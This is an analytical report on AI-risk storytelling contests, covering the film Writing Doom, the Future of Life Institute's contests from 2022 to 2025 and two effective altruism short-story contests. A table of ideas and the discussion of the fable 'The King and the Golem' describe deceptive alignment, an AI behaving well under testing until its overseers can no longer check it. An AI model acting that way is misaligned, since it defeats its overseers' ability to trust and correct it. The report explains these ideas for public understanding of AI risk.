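Max concludes that once people build something smarter than themselves in a general way, "we lose control by default". The words come almost unchanged from the contest brief, and the Future of Life Institute said it gave the extra $20,000 partly because of the film's ability to deliver the contest's key message. But Shepherd also has Max say that this is hypothetical, that the arguments are fuzzy and that it may never happen. Max reports that experts disagree about the timing, with dates from 2030 to 2070, whereas the brief told entrants there was a 10% chance by 2027.

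The writers can't find a way for humanity to win. Max complains that Western stories train people to believe every fight can be won, when sometimes people just lose. The producers tell Jerry to "drop the super" and write about ordinary AI. At the end, Max suggests setting the season in the present, while there is still time, and making it about preventing a superintelligence. The others add a pause in the arms race, research and international agreements to the plot, and they start work.

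### How Shepherd made it, and at what cost

The Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Suzy Shepherd on Imagining Superintelligence and "Writing Doom"* (2024) appeared two weeks after the film. Nearly 18 minutes of it were about feedback and alternative characters, and it also covered humour and concise writing.

The best public estimate of the cost comes from a commenter on an effective altruism forum, who thought that Shepherd had spent less than $20,000, not counting her time. If she spent more than $10,000, she would have lost money even if she won, because that was the largest prize when she entered. The $20,000 that FLI added later may have covered her expenses, but probably not much of her labour. She must have had reasons besides money to make the film.

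### The audience for Writing Doom

*Writing Doom* came out on 24 October 2024. A reader commenting on Abramovitch and Austin's *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (September 2025) put the film's YouTube views at 507,000. By October 2026 it had 1.2 million, according to Shepherd's funding request on Manifund. That is about 28 times the number of subscribers to FLI's newsletter when the contest ended, and two thirds of the audience for Hank Green's sponsored episode.

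The film gained about 46,000 views a month in its first eleven months and slightly more than 50,000 a month in the following year. YouTube's recommendations probably brought many of the later views, which came so long after the contest that FLI's publicity can hardly explain them. In *[Repost from Linkedin] Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), a blogger describes finding the film in a YouTube feed and watching it to the credits. The blogger recommends it to people of any background because its one AI researcher "does not speak technical".

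A view doesn't mean somebody watched all 27 minutes. After talking to video makers, Abramovitch and Austin generally assumed that people watch about a third of a video. Someone who watched a third of *Writing Doom*, or nine minutes, would probably have heard about the chess program but not the game, and wouldn't have seen the ending.

Some of those who stayed were enthusiastic. On the anniversary of the film's release, Pluimers (2025) copied eleven YouTube comments into a blog post titled *Writing Doom*. Several quote a favourite analogy, such as the five-year-old's company or the tree that people cut down to make a guitar. Someone who had worked in machine learning since before the boom in language models was delighted to hear these arguments "articulated with comedy and wit". Another viewer, evidently trying to fix a weak spot, rewrote the scene in which Max can't explain how the AI would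 kill everyone. In the new version, he writes down a plan and shows it only to Gail, who is horrified and agrees that it would work.

These comments show which parts people remembered, but they come from viewers who cared enough to write and from one blogger's selection. At least three of the eleven came from people who already knew the subject, two through work or study in machine learning and one through Bostrom's book. Pluimers liked the film enough to share it but doubted that a superintelligence would arrive within a lifetime. None of the eleven comments mentions the ending, with its plans for a pause, research and international agreements.

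### Seat at the Table

Shepherd's next film, *Seat at the Table* (2026), is about a girl called Eva who visits her father's AI company. There she meets Liam, the company's main AI system, and imagines him as a polite and precocious child. One of the company's founders says that the newest version, Liam 7, is too dangerous to release, and Eva begins to wonder whether her father can control what he has made.

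Suzy Shepherd announced the film on the Effective Altruism Forum, where she wrote that it is for people who know fairly little about AI. She wanted to bring them up to date quickly on what the technology is and how far it has come. Newcomers watching *Writing Doom* have to follow a long argument about a machine that nobody has built, while *Seat at the Table* is about a family, a product and a decision about whether to release it.

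Shepherd also reverses her best-known analogy. Humanity is the five-year-old in *Writing Doom*, and the AI is the adult whom the child can't judge, but in *Seat at the Table* the AI looks like the child. This makes it easy to grasp that a parent may lose control of something as it grows up. But it encourages viewers to credit the AI with a child's feelings, the habit the characters in *Writing Doom* keep accusing one another of. Shepherd partly guards against this by having Eva imagine the child.

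She raised money for *Seat at the Table* from the Long-Term Future Fund and FLI, which had given her a prize for a finished film and now helped pay for one in advance. By then both funders could watch *Writing Doom* and look up its audience, which removes much of the guesswork from a grant and is a benefit of the contest beyond the prize money. She can't go back to the Long-Term Future Fund for a third film. EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* directs applicants to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

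The first reactions on the forum were warm. One reader thanked Shepherd for making the topic more accessible and liked the choice to show AI models as children. Another thought the film would work for people who know little about AI, and offered to help with scripts or music for the next one. But the forum's readers are not the film's intended audience, and they could only guess how a newcomer would respond. Shepherd asked them to show the film to people who ought to understand AI better and, if possible, to report what happened. She wrote that such anecdotes about *Writing Doom* had been extremely helpful, because it is always hard to tell what effect a film is having.

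### Doom and motivation

Shepherd struggled with the early drafts of *Seat at the Table*, which focused more on the risks. She got past this by remembering that AI had first attracted her because it was interesting, not only because it was important. She then gave the film a sense of wonder, which she thinks made it far better.

She has since come to think that AI stories, including her own, tend to be "doomy to the point of demotivating". The usual remedy is to show how good the future could be, but that barely motivates her. For her third project, she wants to try "making prevention sexy" instead.

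*Writing Doom* gives some support to her diagnosis. Almost all of the film shows that humanity can't win, only its last moments deal with what people might do about it, and the comments Pluimers collected are about the defeat. That doesn't prove the film demotivated anyone, since fear might have led some viewers to act, and a list of favourite lines doesn't show what they did afterwards.

Her new plan resembles the season that Max proposes at the end of *Writing Doom*. Unlike a hopeful vision of the future, it gives the audience people to imitate. Television has long made exciting stories about stopping a bomb or a virus, and the writers in the film covered engineered pandemics in season three. Preventing a superintelligence is harder to dramatise because people who negotiate a treaty on AI may never learn whether they prevented anything, whereas a bomb squad knows it has succeeded when the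 timer stops.

Shepherd has told funders little about the story, which she described on the forum as "still a delicate little flame". In 2026 she asked donors on Manifund for $10,000 to pay for her time while she researches, structures and writes it. She expects to find the money for the film itself elsewhere once she has something concrete to pitch. She estimates that a quick grant would bring the project forward by two to three months, partly because she would otherwise have to take on corporate work. The main risks she names are that she might not have a pitch ready in time or might find that the idea doesn't work.

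In 2024 FLI offered $10,000 for a finished film. The proposal for its successor requests the same amount for a few months of thinking, with no promise of a script. Manifund's experimental AI rating system, which runs on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5, assessed the proposal on 14 October 2026. The system lowered its rating because the proposal was vague about the new project, but still rated it a good bet because of the contest win, the 1.2 million views and the small amount requested.

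## How the Future of Life Institute's contests changed their message, 2022 to 2025

In 2022, the Future of Life Institute backed two contests for hopeful stories about advanced AI. In 2024, the year it rewarded *Writing Doom*, it asked for warnings, and in 2025 it asked for works that would spread an essay against building superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre promoted the hopeful contests as FLI's executive vice-president and wrote the 2025 essay as its executive director, so new leaders with different views can't fully explain the change.

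### Worlds where AI had already arrived

FLI had asked for optimistic stories before. For Earth Day in 2019, it sponsored a short-fiction contest with a group called Sapiens Plurum, asked writers for their vision of a better future, and received hundreds of stories. In the winner, Robin Burke's *Mildred 302.0* (2019), a digital character finds grandparents tiresome because she has to slow her processors to talk to them.

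The Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened its Worldbuilding Contest in January 2022. FLI's *Worldbuilding competition* page describes media depictions of the future as "overwhelmingly dystopian", and FLI wanted plausible alternatives that people would like to live in. The subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person across most kinds of intellectual work. Every entry had to be set in 2045, at least five years after AGI arrived, in a world where the US, the EU and China were in an uneasy balance of power and there had been no major wars or other global catastrophes.

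Teams then had to explain how the world got there. They filled in a timeline with two events and one statistic for each year, wrote two stories about a day in somebody's life, and answered 14 questions, including how their world had kept AGI safe and avoided an arms race. They also made a picture, a video, a piece of music or something similar. A full entry could be nearly 6,000 words long, not counting the timeline. First prize was $20,000. FLI advertised more than $100,000 in prizes, although those it listed at the launch totaled at most $70,000.

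In its launch post on an effective altruism forum, the Future of Life Institute wrote that it wanted to get people thinking more positively, find ideas for its policy work, meet collaborators from outside its network and improve its own messages. The organisers theorised that a vivid picture of disaster makes people respond to the possibility of it, however unlikely, and may turn them against the technology altogether. They thought that telling people a lot can be done to reduce the risk isn't enough, because people have no reason to accept any risk unless they also hear what they stand to gain.

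Under this theory, turning an audience against AGI counts as a failure. That makes sense for a funder that wants AGI built carefully, but a funder that wants nobody to build AGI would consider it a success. FLI moved towards the second position over the next three years, which made its own objection to frightening stories much weaker.

Forum readers criticised the contest's premise. Several expected superintelligence to follow soon after AGI and transform the world beyond recognition, so they thought no story that obeyed the rules could be plausible. One worried that people would learn wrong assumptions from the stories. An organiser replied that the aim was a scenario that was interesting but "not too interesting", and that it made sense to vary one thing at a time. The organiser also cited a forecast on Metaculus that then gave about a 20% chance of the transition from AGI to superintelligence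 taking more than five years, which made the contest's scenario the less likely one.

Another reader made a stronger objection by comparing the contest to an imaginary one held in January 2020 for hopeful stories about COVID. Writers would have made the virus less infectious, masks more effective and the public more obedient. A government that planned from these stories might have imposed lockdowns harsh enough to do damage but too mild to stop the virus. Similarly, writers who have to depict a good future with AGI will be tempted to assume that AGI is easy to control. The reader suggested that entrants start from realistic conditions and reach the good future only through human actions, however difficult.

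### A Cambridge team's utopia

The contest drew 144 teams, made up of 352 people from 44 countries. FLI picked 20 finalists and invited the public to comment on them. Wagner, who was also competing, recommended favourites among the rival entries to other forum readers in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*.

A team of seven researchers from two Cambridge centres, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), won a second prize of $10,000 for a world called "Meraki". FLI had hoped to meet people from outside its existing network, but it almost certainly already knew of CSER, given the centre's focus on existential risk.

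CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) describes a planet run with the help of a system called the Cores. The central Core, the largest supercomputer ever built, lies underground in Antarctica and directs continental and regional Cores, which handle administration. The Cores are too alien for people to talk to, so embodied "Avatars" with friendly personalities work as teachers, doctors, therapists and diplomats. Fewer and fewer people need to work, and many take up education or hobbies. Officers from the Preservation and Alignment Organisation, a United Nations agency, check that the central Core takes account of values and cultures from around the world.

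The team credits humanity's survival partly to this agency but mostly to a vast increase in funding for AI alignment from the late 2020s. People could choose to provide more funding, so this explanation partly meets the forum reader's standard. But the summary leaves out what the researchers discovered with the money. If alignment is easier in Meraki than in reality, the same spending might not save humanity.

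The agency is a weak safeguard too. An AI system created it, and some of its officers are Avatars, machines that constantly receive instructions from the Cores, the system they oversee. The human officers may make up for this, but they would have to notice when the Avatars were wrong about a system that no person can understand.

Two years later, FLI gave a prize to *The Great Plan*, Karl von Wendt's story about people who blindly follow an AI they can't understand. Meraki has a similar arrangement, with a giant computer that most people rarely notice and nobody can fully comprehend. This was presented as a bright future in 2022 but as a warning in 2024, and the difference is mainly whether the reader learns that the AI means well.

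FLI had considered asking screenwriters and filmmakers to turn the winning worlds into fiction, or publishing the short stories in well-known outlets. It later made a podcast, *Imagine a World*, interviewing the creators of eight of the worlds. The fifth episode, *Imagine: What if AI-enabled life extension allowed some people to live forever?*, has 78 plays on the podcast site Zencastr. People may also have listened elsewhere, but the podcast would have needed thousands of times as many listeners to match the audience for *Writing Doom*.

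### A murder mystery for television

FLI's second contest of 2022 was for professional storytellers. Hollywood, Health & Society ran the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest with FLI, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and the Writers Guild of America East. The programme, based at the University of Southern California, gives film and television writers accurate information for their plots. *FLI June 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) called the contest "very much a follow-up initiative" to the Worldbuilding Contest. Writers had to submit the first episode of a series set in a future that most people would want to live in, and explain how the world got there.

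In October 2022, television writers, producers and subject experts chose five finalists from nearly 100 scripts, and each finalist received a $7,500 fellowship. In April 2023 Oriana Schwindt won the $20,000 grand prize for *Merryville*, about a murder in a small Pennsylvania town that has been a model of peace, prosperity and sustainability for 50 years, according to Hollywood, Health & Society (2023).

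The murder in Schwindt's peaceful town gives her characters something to fight, which a utopia hardly provides. The writers in *Writing Doom* have the opposite problem, a villain too strong for anyone to beat. Schwindt described herself as an "inveterate doomer" who had wanted to challenge herself by imagining a better world for once, and said she enjoyed solving society's problems and then introducing new ones. The judges praised the combination of a successful new order with a detective thriller.

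It is less clear what *Merryville* would teach viewers about AI. The organisers' plot summary doesn't mention AI, though Schwindt's mentor, the television producer Neal Baer, praised her story about technology's potential for doing good. In the contest brief, the organisers had asked for peace, sustainability and fairness as well as beneficial AI, so a writer could satisfy most of the brief with AI in the background.

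The contest combined a prize with something like a grant, because the fellowships paid finalists well before the organisers chose a winner. Schwindt said Baer's feedback was crucial to her win. The organisers could therefore influence a promising script before making the final award, which a funder can't do in a contest for finished works. In all, the five writers received $57,500. A script for a first episode has almost no audience until somebody films it, and the organisers named no studio or network when they announced the winner.

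FLI also gave the University of Southern California $170,000 to support Hollywood, Health & Society. According to FLI's *University of Southern California* (2023), the grant was for education about the risks of nuclear weapons and of irresponsible uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons, and for encouraging positive visions of a future with responsible AI. FLI lists its part in launching the Blue Sky contest separately, so the grant may not have paid for that contest's prizes.

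The grant shows that FLI also funded warnings during its hopeful period. But those warnings were about how people might misuse AI. They didn't contradict the two contests, because a viewer could be alarmed by autonomous weapons and still look forward to AGI.

### An essay as the contest brief

After the 2024 contest on the risks of superintelligence, FLI based its next one on Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023). Aguirre posted the first version in November 2023, half a year before the 2024 contest opened, and the fourth in March 2025.

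According to the website Keep the Future Human, he argues that unchecked development of AI that is smarter than people, autonomous and general-purpose will "almost inevitably" lead to the replacement of humans. He rejects the idea that AGI and superintelligence are bound to come, calling it "a choice masquerading as fate". In the chapter on what to do instead, he proposes hard global limits that would keep AI's general capability at roughly the human level. Companies could keep building what he calls Tool AI, which helps people without replacing them.

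The 2024 brief defined superintelligence only by performance but warned about agents. Aguirre closed this gap by including autonomy. In Aguirre's version, the danger comes from high capability, generality and autonomy together, which also lets writers recommend that developers leave out one of the three.

The contest page presented a stricter position than Aguirre's essay. On the page, FLI described AGI as human-level AI and called for preventing its development, whereas Aguirre's proposed limits would allow AI up to about that level.

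The simplest explanation for FLI's change of message is that it came to expect AGI much sooner. The rules of the Worldbuilding Contest, which FLI wrote before ChatGPT existed, allowed AGI to arrive as late as 2040. In 2025 FLI told entrants that humanity was on the brink of developing it. Stopping AGI seems more urgent if it is nearly here and nobody knows how to control it than if there are two decades left to consider what a good future with it would be like.

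### Rules and prizes in 2025

FLI launched the contest on 3 September 2025 and closed it on 30 November. Almost any digital work was eligible, including a plank for a political party's platform and an anthology from a workshop. FLI offered five grand prizes of $10,000, up to five special prizes of $2,500 and ten prizes of $5,000 for runners-up, who had been unpaid in 2024.

The rules on the Keep The Future Human contest page limited entries to 20 minutes, or about 3,500 words if written. The limit made sense, since the 2024 judges had complained repeatedly about length, but it would have excluded at least two of that year's winners, *Writing Doom* and Dr Waku's interview with Yoshua Bengio.

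FLI encouraged entrants to submit a distribution plan that named a specific audience, the channel where the work would appear and how people would find out about it. Prize-winners with especially strong plans could receive a further $500 or more to promote their work. The judges assessed the plan along with the work, its title and its thumbnail image. FLI notified winners in early December so they could publish in the 48 hours before the public announcement. Anyone who published earlier faced disqualification.

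This was an improvement on 2024, when FLI hoped that works would reach a wide audience but didn't ask makers how. Still, $500 is small compared with the cost of reaching strangers. FLI also set the prizes before the works had an audience, so it rewarded makers for describing how they would find viewers and paid nothing extra to those who succeeded.

FLI also gave a $30 Amazon voucher to anyone whose referral led to a sincere entry. The new entrant did not need to know anything about AI. This makes more sense if FLI also saw the entrants as an audience. It advised them to set aside two to three hours for the essay before choosing what to make. Several hundred people therefore had a reason to study Aguirre's argument closely, even if nobody saw their work.

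The Future of Life Institute (FLI) advertised the vouchers on the effective altruism forum and described the contest there as one for media that "raises awareness of AI existential risks". The contest page put more emphasis on visions of a positive future and on action. FLI seems to have chosen the forum description to suit the forum's readers, who were already familiar with existential risk.

### The criteria of 2024 and 2025 compared

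| | 2024 contest | 2025 contest |
|---|---|---|
| First criterion | Effectiveness at conveying the risks of superintelligence | Engagement with the essay's key ideas, and help in spreading them and motivating action |
| Second criterion | Scientific accuracy and plausibility | Craft and creative execution |
| Third criterion | Accessibility and portability | Accessibility and portability, including the distribution plan |
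| Judges | Nine, one of them from FLI's staff | Aguirre and FLI colleagues |
| Recommended reading | Eleven items, three of them sceptical | The essay |
| Maximum length | None stated | 20 minutes |

The new criterion of creative execution made official what the judges had already rewarded in 2024. Makers now knew that craft counted.

The loss of the scientific accuracy criterion matters more. FLI had a reasonable case for dropping it, because entrants had to show that they understood the essay, which supplied the science, and its author, Aguirre, was well placed to catch misreadings. But this tests whether a work is faithful to the essay. If Aguirre is mistaken about something, an entrant who repeats the mistake loses nothing, and one who corrects it may seem to have missed the point. In 2024, a judge could at least have marked down an entry for treating a disputed forecast as settled.

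The first criterion left some room for disagreement, since entrants had only to "explore or engage with" the essay's ideas. A story about a country that adopts Aguirre's limits and regrets it would meet that criterion. But entries also had to contribute to the contest's goals, one of which was to motivate real-world action to further the ideas, and a sceptical story could hardly do that. The reading list also no longer included the sceptics who had been on it in 2024, so entrants who wanted to answer objections had to find those objections themselves.

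Having Aguirre as a judge added to this. An author can tell better than anyone whether someone has understood an essay, but is badly placed to notice where it will confuse newcomers or fail to persuade them. Most of the 2024 judges had worked in communications outside FLI, and they commented on these problems.

FLI still welcomed hopeful entries, writing that people need visions of a positive future with AI. It listed a prize for the best positive vision among its examples of possible special prizes, and it suggested a story about somebody in 2050 looking back on how humanity came to flourish. Kayode Adekoya took up that idea in the entry *When the Machines Remembered Us* (2025), in which an economist and teacher in Lagos recalls how the world went from near-chaos to cooperation.

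But the essay had changed what a hopeful story could contain. The 2022 rules required every good future to include AGI, while in 2025 a good future was one in which people had stopped short of AGI and used AI as a tool. The Cambridge team's Meraki, where autonomous machines run much of the world and create their own institutions, would have been what Aguirre wants to prevent. Even Adekoya's story fits the essay awkwardly, because its AI systems come to show compassion, which a tool doesn't need.

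### The winners of 2025

The contest drew more than 300 entries, over twice as many as the Worldbuilding Contest, and FLI awarded more than $100,000, according to its *Wrapping up 2025* (2025). FLI awarded nine special prizes instead of the planned maximum of five. At most one entry in twelve won money, compared with about one in thirty in 2024.

Three of the five grand prizes went to games, which had received only honourable mentions in 2024. Games suit a contest about action because players have to make decisions and then see the results.

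*A browser game about AI safety* gives the most detailed account of a winning entry, Nick Shapiro's browser game *The Choice Before Us*. The player runs a small AI laboratory and soon has a rival. If the player builds too slowly, the rival takes resources, but if the player builds too fast without working on alignment, everybody loses. Later, the player can support or oppose a set of safety rules. If the rules pass, the rival will probably cheat and get shut down. The player is still under pressure, because the world has come to depend on the laboratory's advances in medicine, materials and climate technology. The player wins by building Tool AI with a limited scope. As the AI becomes more powerful, the game's interface starts to misbehave, which Shapiro intended to make misalignment feel real.

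Shapiro avoided the main flaw in *Ctrl+Cmd*, the 2024 game in which almost all technological progress seemed to harm humanity. In his game, some kinds of progress are good and others are bad. The player raises an AI's autonomy, generality and intelligence separately, and disaster comes from pushing all three too far. One early player liked gradually realising this, which suggests that a game can teach Aguirre's distinction without stating it. Another, who had played for only about a minute, expected to be confused at first. Such confusion is a bigger problem for the friends and relatives Shapiro hoped to reach than for readers of a forum on AI.

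The game also makes enforcement look easy. Once the safety rules pass, somebody usually catches the rival cheating and shuts it down. Whether governments could detect and punish a company or country that secretly broke a limit on AI is among the hardest questions about Aguirre's proposal. Shapiro wrote that the game was not a simulation and that he had made some choices for fun, but players can't tell which parts he simplified for fun and which he believes. This game about restraint has the same problem that the forum reader raised in 2022 with the COVID example.

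In Radina Kraeva's *The Alignment Game*, the player is a government's "AI Policy Czar" in 2025 and 2026. The player makes seven decisions, on matters such as limits on computing power, legal liability and international cooperation, which affect the risk from AGI and the public's trust and lead to one of six futures. In *The AI After Tomorrow*, a print-at-home board game by Beatrice Malfa and Paolo Tognozzi, two players work together to find four solutions that contain an AGI before six consequences occur. The cooperative format suits an argument that nobody wins the race to AGI, because the players win or lose together. But it leaves out the main obstacle to an agreement between rival companies or countries, which is that each may gain by breaking it.

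The other two grand prizes went to a video and a short story. *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, a 3D animation by Vin Sixsmith and Renzo Stadhouder, presents the race to AGI, four measures to prevent an uncontrolled one, and actions viewers can take. Vaibhav Jain's story *The Button* is about an alignment researcher at a leading AI company who is terrified that her side will win the race. Jain wanted to portray people who build AGI without wanting to, a perspective he considers the most overlooked in the debate.

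The 2024 contest asked entrants to explain a threat, while the 2025 grand prize winners spend more of their time on companies, governments and the race between them. This gives audiences more to act on than *Writing Doom* did, but it also requires them to accept more, because somebody who doubts that AGI is dangerous has little reason to care which policies contain it.

FLI gave no audience figures with the results. It announced the results in a newsletter with more than 70,000 subscribers, up from about 43,000 at the end of the 2024 contest. The contest appeared in that issue after items on a report about AI companies' safety practices, a presidential order on state AI laws and a new law in New York.

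### After the contests

FLI doesn't appear to have run another creative contest in 2026; it mentions none in its summaries of that year's newsletters. On its home page, FLI lists recent projects including a campaign called *Protect What's Human*, a *Pro-Human AI Declaration* and a *Pro-Human Assembly*, which met in Washington. FLI's public campaigns have thus taken up the theme of Aguirre's essay.

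FLI still pays storytellers, but now mainly through grants. One priority of its Digital Media Accelerator is the industry's "race-to-replace", which is close to the subject of the 2025 contest.

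## Short-story contests in the effective altruism community

Effective altruists held two writing contests, in 2021 and 2023, and received mostly prose. A small prize covers more of the cost of a short story than of a film, because a story needs no actors, animators or programmers. But stories are harder to spread than films, and both contests started on forums whose readers already knew a good deal about AI risk.

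### The EA Forum contest of 2021

The EA Forum is the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that supports the movement, provided $10,000 for the EA Forum Creative Writing Contest, and the donor Owen Cotton-Barratt added $12,000. Aaron Gertler, who organised the contest, wanted stories and creative nonfiction that people could read in one sitting and that might lead them to learn more about effective altruism. AI risk was one possible subject among others.

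Gertler argued that stories had helped the movement grow and gave four examples, which EA Forum's *Winners of the Creative Writing Contest* reproduces. The first was *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle*, an essay by the philosopher Peter Singer. The second was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long fan-fiction novel that introduced many readers to AI risk. The third was a nonfiction piece about smallpox that people have read aloud in conference halls. The fourth was *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant*, which seems to have impressed a prominent entrepreneur who later gave tens of millions of dollars to related causes.

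Gertler picked these successes after the fact, and nobody has counted the stories that recruited no one. Only one of the successes, the Dragon-Tyrant, is a short story. But if it deserves even one per cent of the credit for the entrepreneur's donations, it was worth far more than $22,000. A funder who reasons this way can accept that nearly all stories will have no effect.

Entrants had to publish their work on the forum by 29 October 2021. Writers soon pointed out that this would make their stories hard to sell, because magazines usually want to be the first to publish a story. Gertler then allowed private submissions, though winning stories still had to appear on the forum. The first-prize story was submitted privately, according to *Creative Writing Contest* (Gertler, 2021), so the original rule might have kept it out. The $10,000 prize was far more than a magazine would normally pay,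 but the story was published for an audience of effective altruists.

Existing stories were also eligible, and anyone who nominated someone else's story could earn up to $150 if it won. Two of the fifteen winning entries came from such referrals. The prize can't have caused anyone to write those two, though it may have brought them new readers.

### Few winners about AI

First prize went to *The Unweaving of a Beautiful Thing*, by a writer called atb, about a witch who tries to trap Death in a spell. Two stories tied for second place, so the judges added another $3,000 prize for the best nonfiction entry, Jackson Wagner's account of the prehistoric eruption of the Toba supervolcano. They also gave three prizes of $1,000 and eight of $250, which brought the total to $24,000.

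AI appears in none of the fifteen titles, but at least one of the works features it. Jamie Wahls's *Utopia, lol?*, which won $250, has a powerful AI that looks after humanity. Gertler's suggestions to entrants had included a story about AI risk catchy enough to replace the paperclip maximiser as the best-known example. Three years later, Suzy Shepherd adapted the paperclip example for *Writing Doom*.

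Some entrants wrote about AI and won nothing. In *The Magical World of Lucy and Leo*, a girl has an AI pet lion from a factory that makes autonomous toys. Its author wanted to show both the dangers and the potential of artificial general intelligence. In *The Dark Green Bottle*, which never mentions AI, a king learns of spirits that grant wishes. One adviser urges him to find them before somebody with worse intentions does, while another, Sara, worries about rushing. Companies racing to build AI often make the first adviser's argument, so readers who know the subject will recognise it, while others can enjoy a story about greed and haste.

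The results show that a contest with a broad brief is a poor way to get stories about AI. The judges were choosing the best writing about effective altruism in general, so we can't conclude that they disliked stories about AI.

### Nuts and bolts

The AI Fables contest of 2023 had a much narrower subject. It grew out of *AI Fables* (2023), a LessWrong post by the fiction writer Bard. The grantmaker Holden Karnofsky had recently listed messages about AI that he wanted people to spread, including that alignment research is good for society. Bard, who claimed to be "allergic to propaganda" and was unsure how likely a catastrophe was, preferred to give readers the "nuts and bolts", smaller ideas they could use to reach their own conclusions.

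Damon Sasi, who writes fiction as Daystar Eld and had been a judge in 2021, turned the list into a contest brief in *Announcing the AI Fables Writing Contest!* (2023). A story had to involve at least one of the ideas on the list or otherwise help readers understand the risks from AI.

| Idea | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Black boxes | People can't easily tell what a neural network has learned, though research on interpretability may help |
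| Alien minds | An AI is unlikely to think as people do or to value what they take for granted |
| Orthogonality | A very intelligent AI could have almost any goal |
| Instrumental convergence | AI systems with different goals may seek the same means, such as more computers |
| Agents | An AI may pursue goals, or may imitate characters who do |
| Outer misalignment | The makers ask for the wrong thing and get it |
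| Inner misalignment | The makers reward the right thing, but the AI learns a different goal |
| Deceptive alignment | An AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop |
| Recursive improvement | An AI that improves itself may advance too fast for people to react |
| One power or many | A single dominant AI brings different problems from several that compete |
| Arms races | Rivals hurry because the others do, and all end up worse off |
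| AI rights | An AI might deserve rights, but giving them to one with no inner life could make society less safe |

The three kinds of misalignment are easy to confuse. Suppose a king trains a golem, an artificial servant, to guard his granary. If he rewards it for keeping the grain inside, it may shut out the bakers too and starve the city, which is outer misalignment. If he rewards it for stopping thieves, but every thief in training wears a hood, it may learn to stop people in hoods and let in the first bareheaded thief, which is inner misalignment. A deceptively aligned golem wants the grain for itself and guards it faithfully until the king stops checking.

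Bard noted that old tales about golems and djinni already teach outer misalignment, because the servant does exactly what its master said. Bard hoped for a fable that would do the same for inner misalignment. A commenter who had once written about such literal-minded genies called them a trap for writers today. The commenter argued that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence want any particular thing, so a story about choosing the wrong wish assumes the harder problem is solved. Another reader replied that deep learning may never lead to such a system, and that people still need to learn to word their wishes carefully. Both can be right about the danger, but a contest adds more by paying for a story that folklore doesn't already supply than by paying for another genie story.

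The list is less neutral than Bard wanted. Nearly all twelve items are reasons to worry about AI, so they give readers little help in arguing that it isn't dangerous. Sasi made the contest less neutral still by adding two themes: characters who take existential risks seriously without being overwhelmed by dread, and changes in society that might strengthen people's will to face those risks. Writing about either theme means accepting that the risks are serious. Even so, the contest left more to the reader than the Future of Life Institute did in 2025, when entries had to spread the ideas in one essay. Sasi particularly wanted stories that didn't moralise.

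Commenting on the announcement, one reader complained that prizes encouraged writers to imagine only the futures people don't want. Sasi answered that a story can portray a good future and still teach something true about the risks people overcame to reach it. FLI had backed two contests for hopeful futures the year before the announcement.

### Cheap prizes and a retreat

Sasi offered prizes of $1,500, $1,000 and $500 for stories of up to about 6,000 words. Outlines were welcome, and spelling mistakes didn't count against entrants, since somebody could edit a promising story later. Entrants could post a link or send their work privately to protect their first publication rights, which spared them the choice that had troubled writers in 2021.

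The contest drew 33 to 40 submissions, depending on how one counts them, from both beginners and experienced authors. The prize money came to less than $100 per submission. FLI's 2024 contest paid about $390 per entry, but many of its entrants were making films and games.

Authors who submitted by 1 September could also win an invitation to a writing retreat in Oxford, where participants wrote about 21 more stories and scripts. A retreat works more like the Long-Term Future Fund's grants to novelists than like a prize, and it lets the organisers discuss drafts and correct misunderstandings about AI. The retreat produced more than half as many pieces as the open contest, but the organisers have not published judges' scores that would show whether the retreat's pieces were better.

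### The King and the Golem

The winner was Richard Ngo's *The King and the Golem* (2023). A king who has everything except trust asks his subjects to bring him the most trustworthy thing in the kingdom. A farmer offers a plough he has used for years, but it sinks too far into the richer soil near the palace. A merchant brings a dying beggar who has nothing to gain from betrayal. The king offers the beggar revenge on those who wronged him, and the beggar agrees to denounce the merchant. A mother brings her daughter, who says and does only good, but after a month without discipline the girl is as wild as any child at court.

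The king therefore has a golem built. Scholars write its instructions on a scroll in its head, and people watch it for a year and fix its mistakes until it makes no more. It refuses bribes and behaves well when it is free to roam the palace. Scribes keep adding to its knowledge until the king realises that it is wiser than he is and that he could no longer detect a plot. The golem offers to prove its loyalty by standing in a burning building. The king replies that it may have predicted he would save it at the last minute. The golem agrees that an untrustworthy golem might try this, but says its instructions compel it to act differently. Nobody can check this, because many people wrote the instructions over many years. The king takes off his crown, and they stay there until dark.

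The story is mainly about deceptive alignment, but the failed candidates prepare the reader for it. The plough works only in the conditions its owner knows, and the daughter stays good only while somebody corrects her. By the time the golem passes its tests, readers have seen why good behaviour might not last.

Probability shows how strong the king's argument is. Suppose a loyal golem passes every test, and the king initially thinks his golem is equally likely to be loyal or treacherous. If a treacherous golem is clever enough to pass every test too, a thousand successes leave the odds unchanged. But if it would fail one test in ten, it has only about a 35% chance of passing ten in a row, so ten successes should make the king about 74% confident that his golem is loyal. The tests are informative as long as the golem is imperfect at deception, and least informative once it is wiser than the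 king. He did test it when it was weaker, but his scribes have been rewriting its head ever since, so those results may no longer apply.

A newcomer would probably grasp the king's problem, since Ngo uses no technical terms and everyone has wondered whether to trust somebody. But they might not connect it with AI, which the story never mentions. The judges' published comment, which doesn't mention AI either, praised the story's treatment of trust in "people, tools, or beliefs" and noted that trusting nothing also has drawbacks.

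The scroll may also mislead readers. Scholars and scribes write the golem's instructions, as programmers write ordinary software, but there are too many to check. Training produces a neural network's contents, so even its makers don't initially know what each part does. Readers could reasonably think that a more patient team of scribes would solve the problem.

### Stories with several lessons

Alexander Wales, another of the 2021 judges, won second prize for *The Oracle and the Agent*. The judges liked how it shows people deferring to decisions that are better than their own. Each decision is reasonable, but small mistakes and inconsistencies add up to a calamity. The story goes beyond Karl von Wendt's *The Great Plan*, where the mistake is obeying a plan nobody understands, because the advice in Wales's story is good most of the time. The story was not public when Wales won, so nobody outside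 the contest could learn from it yet.

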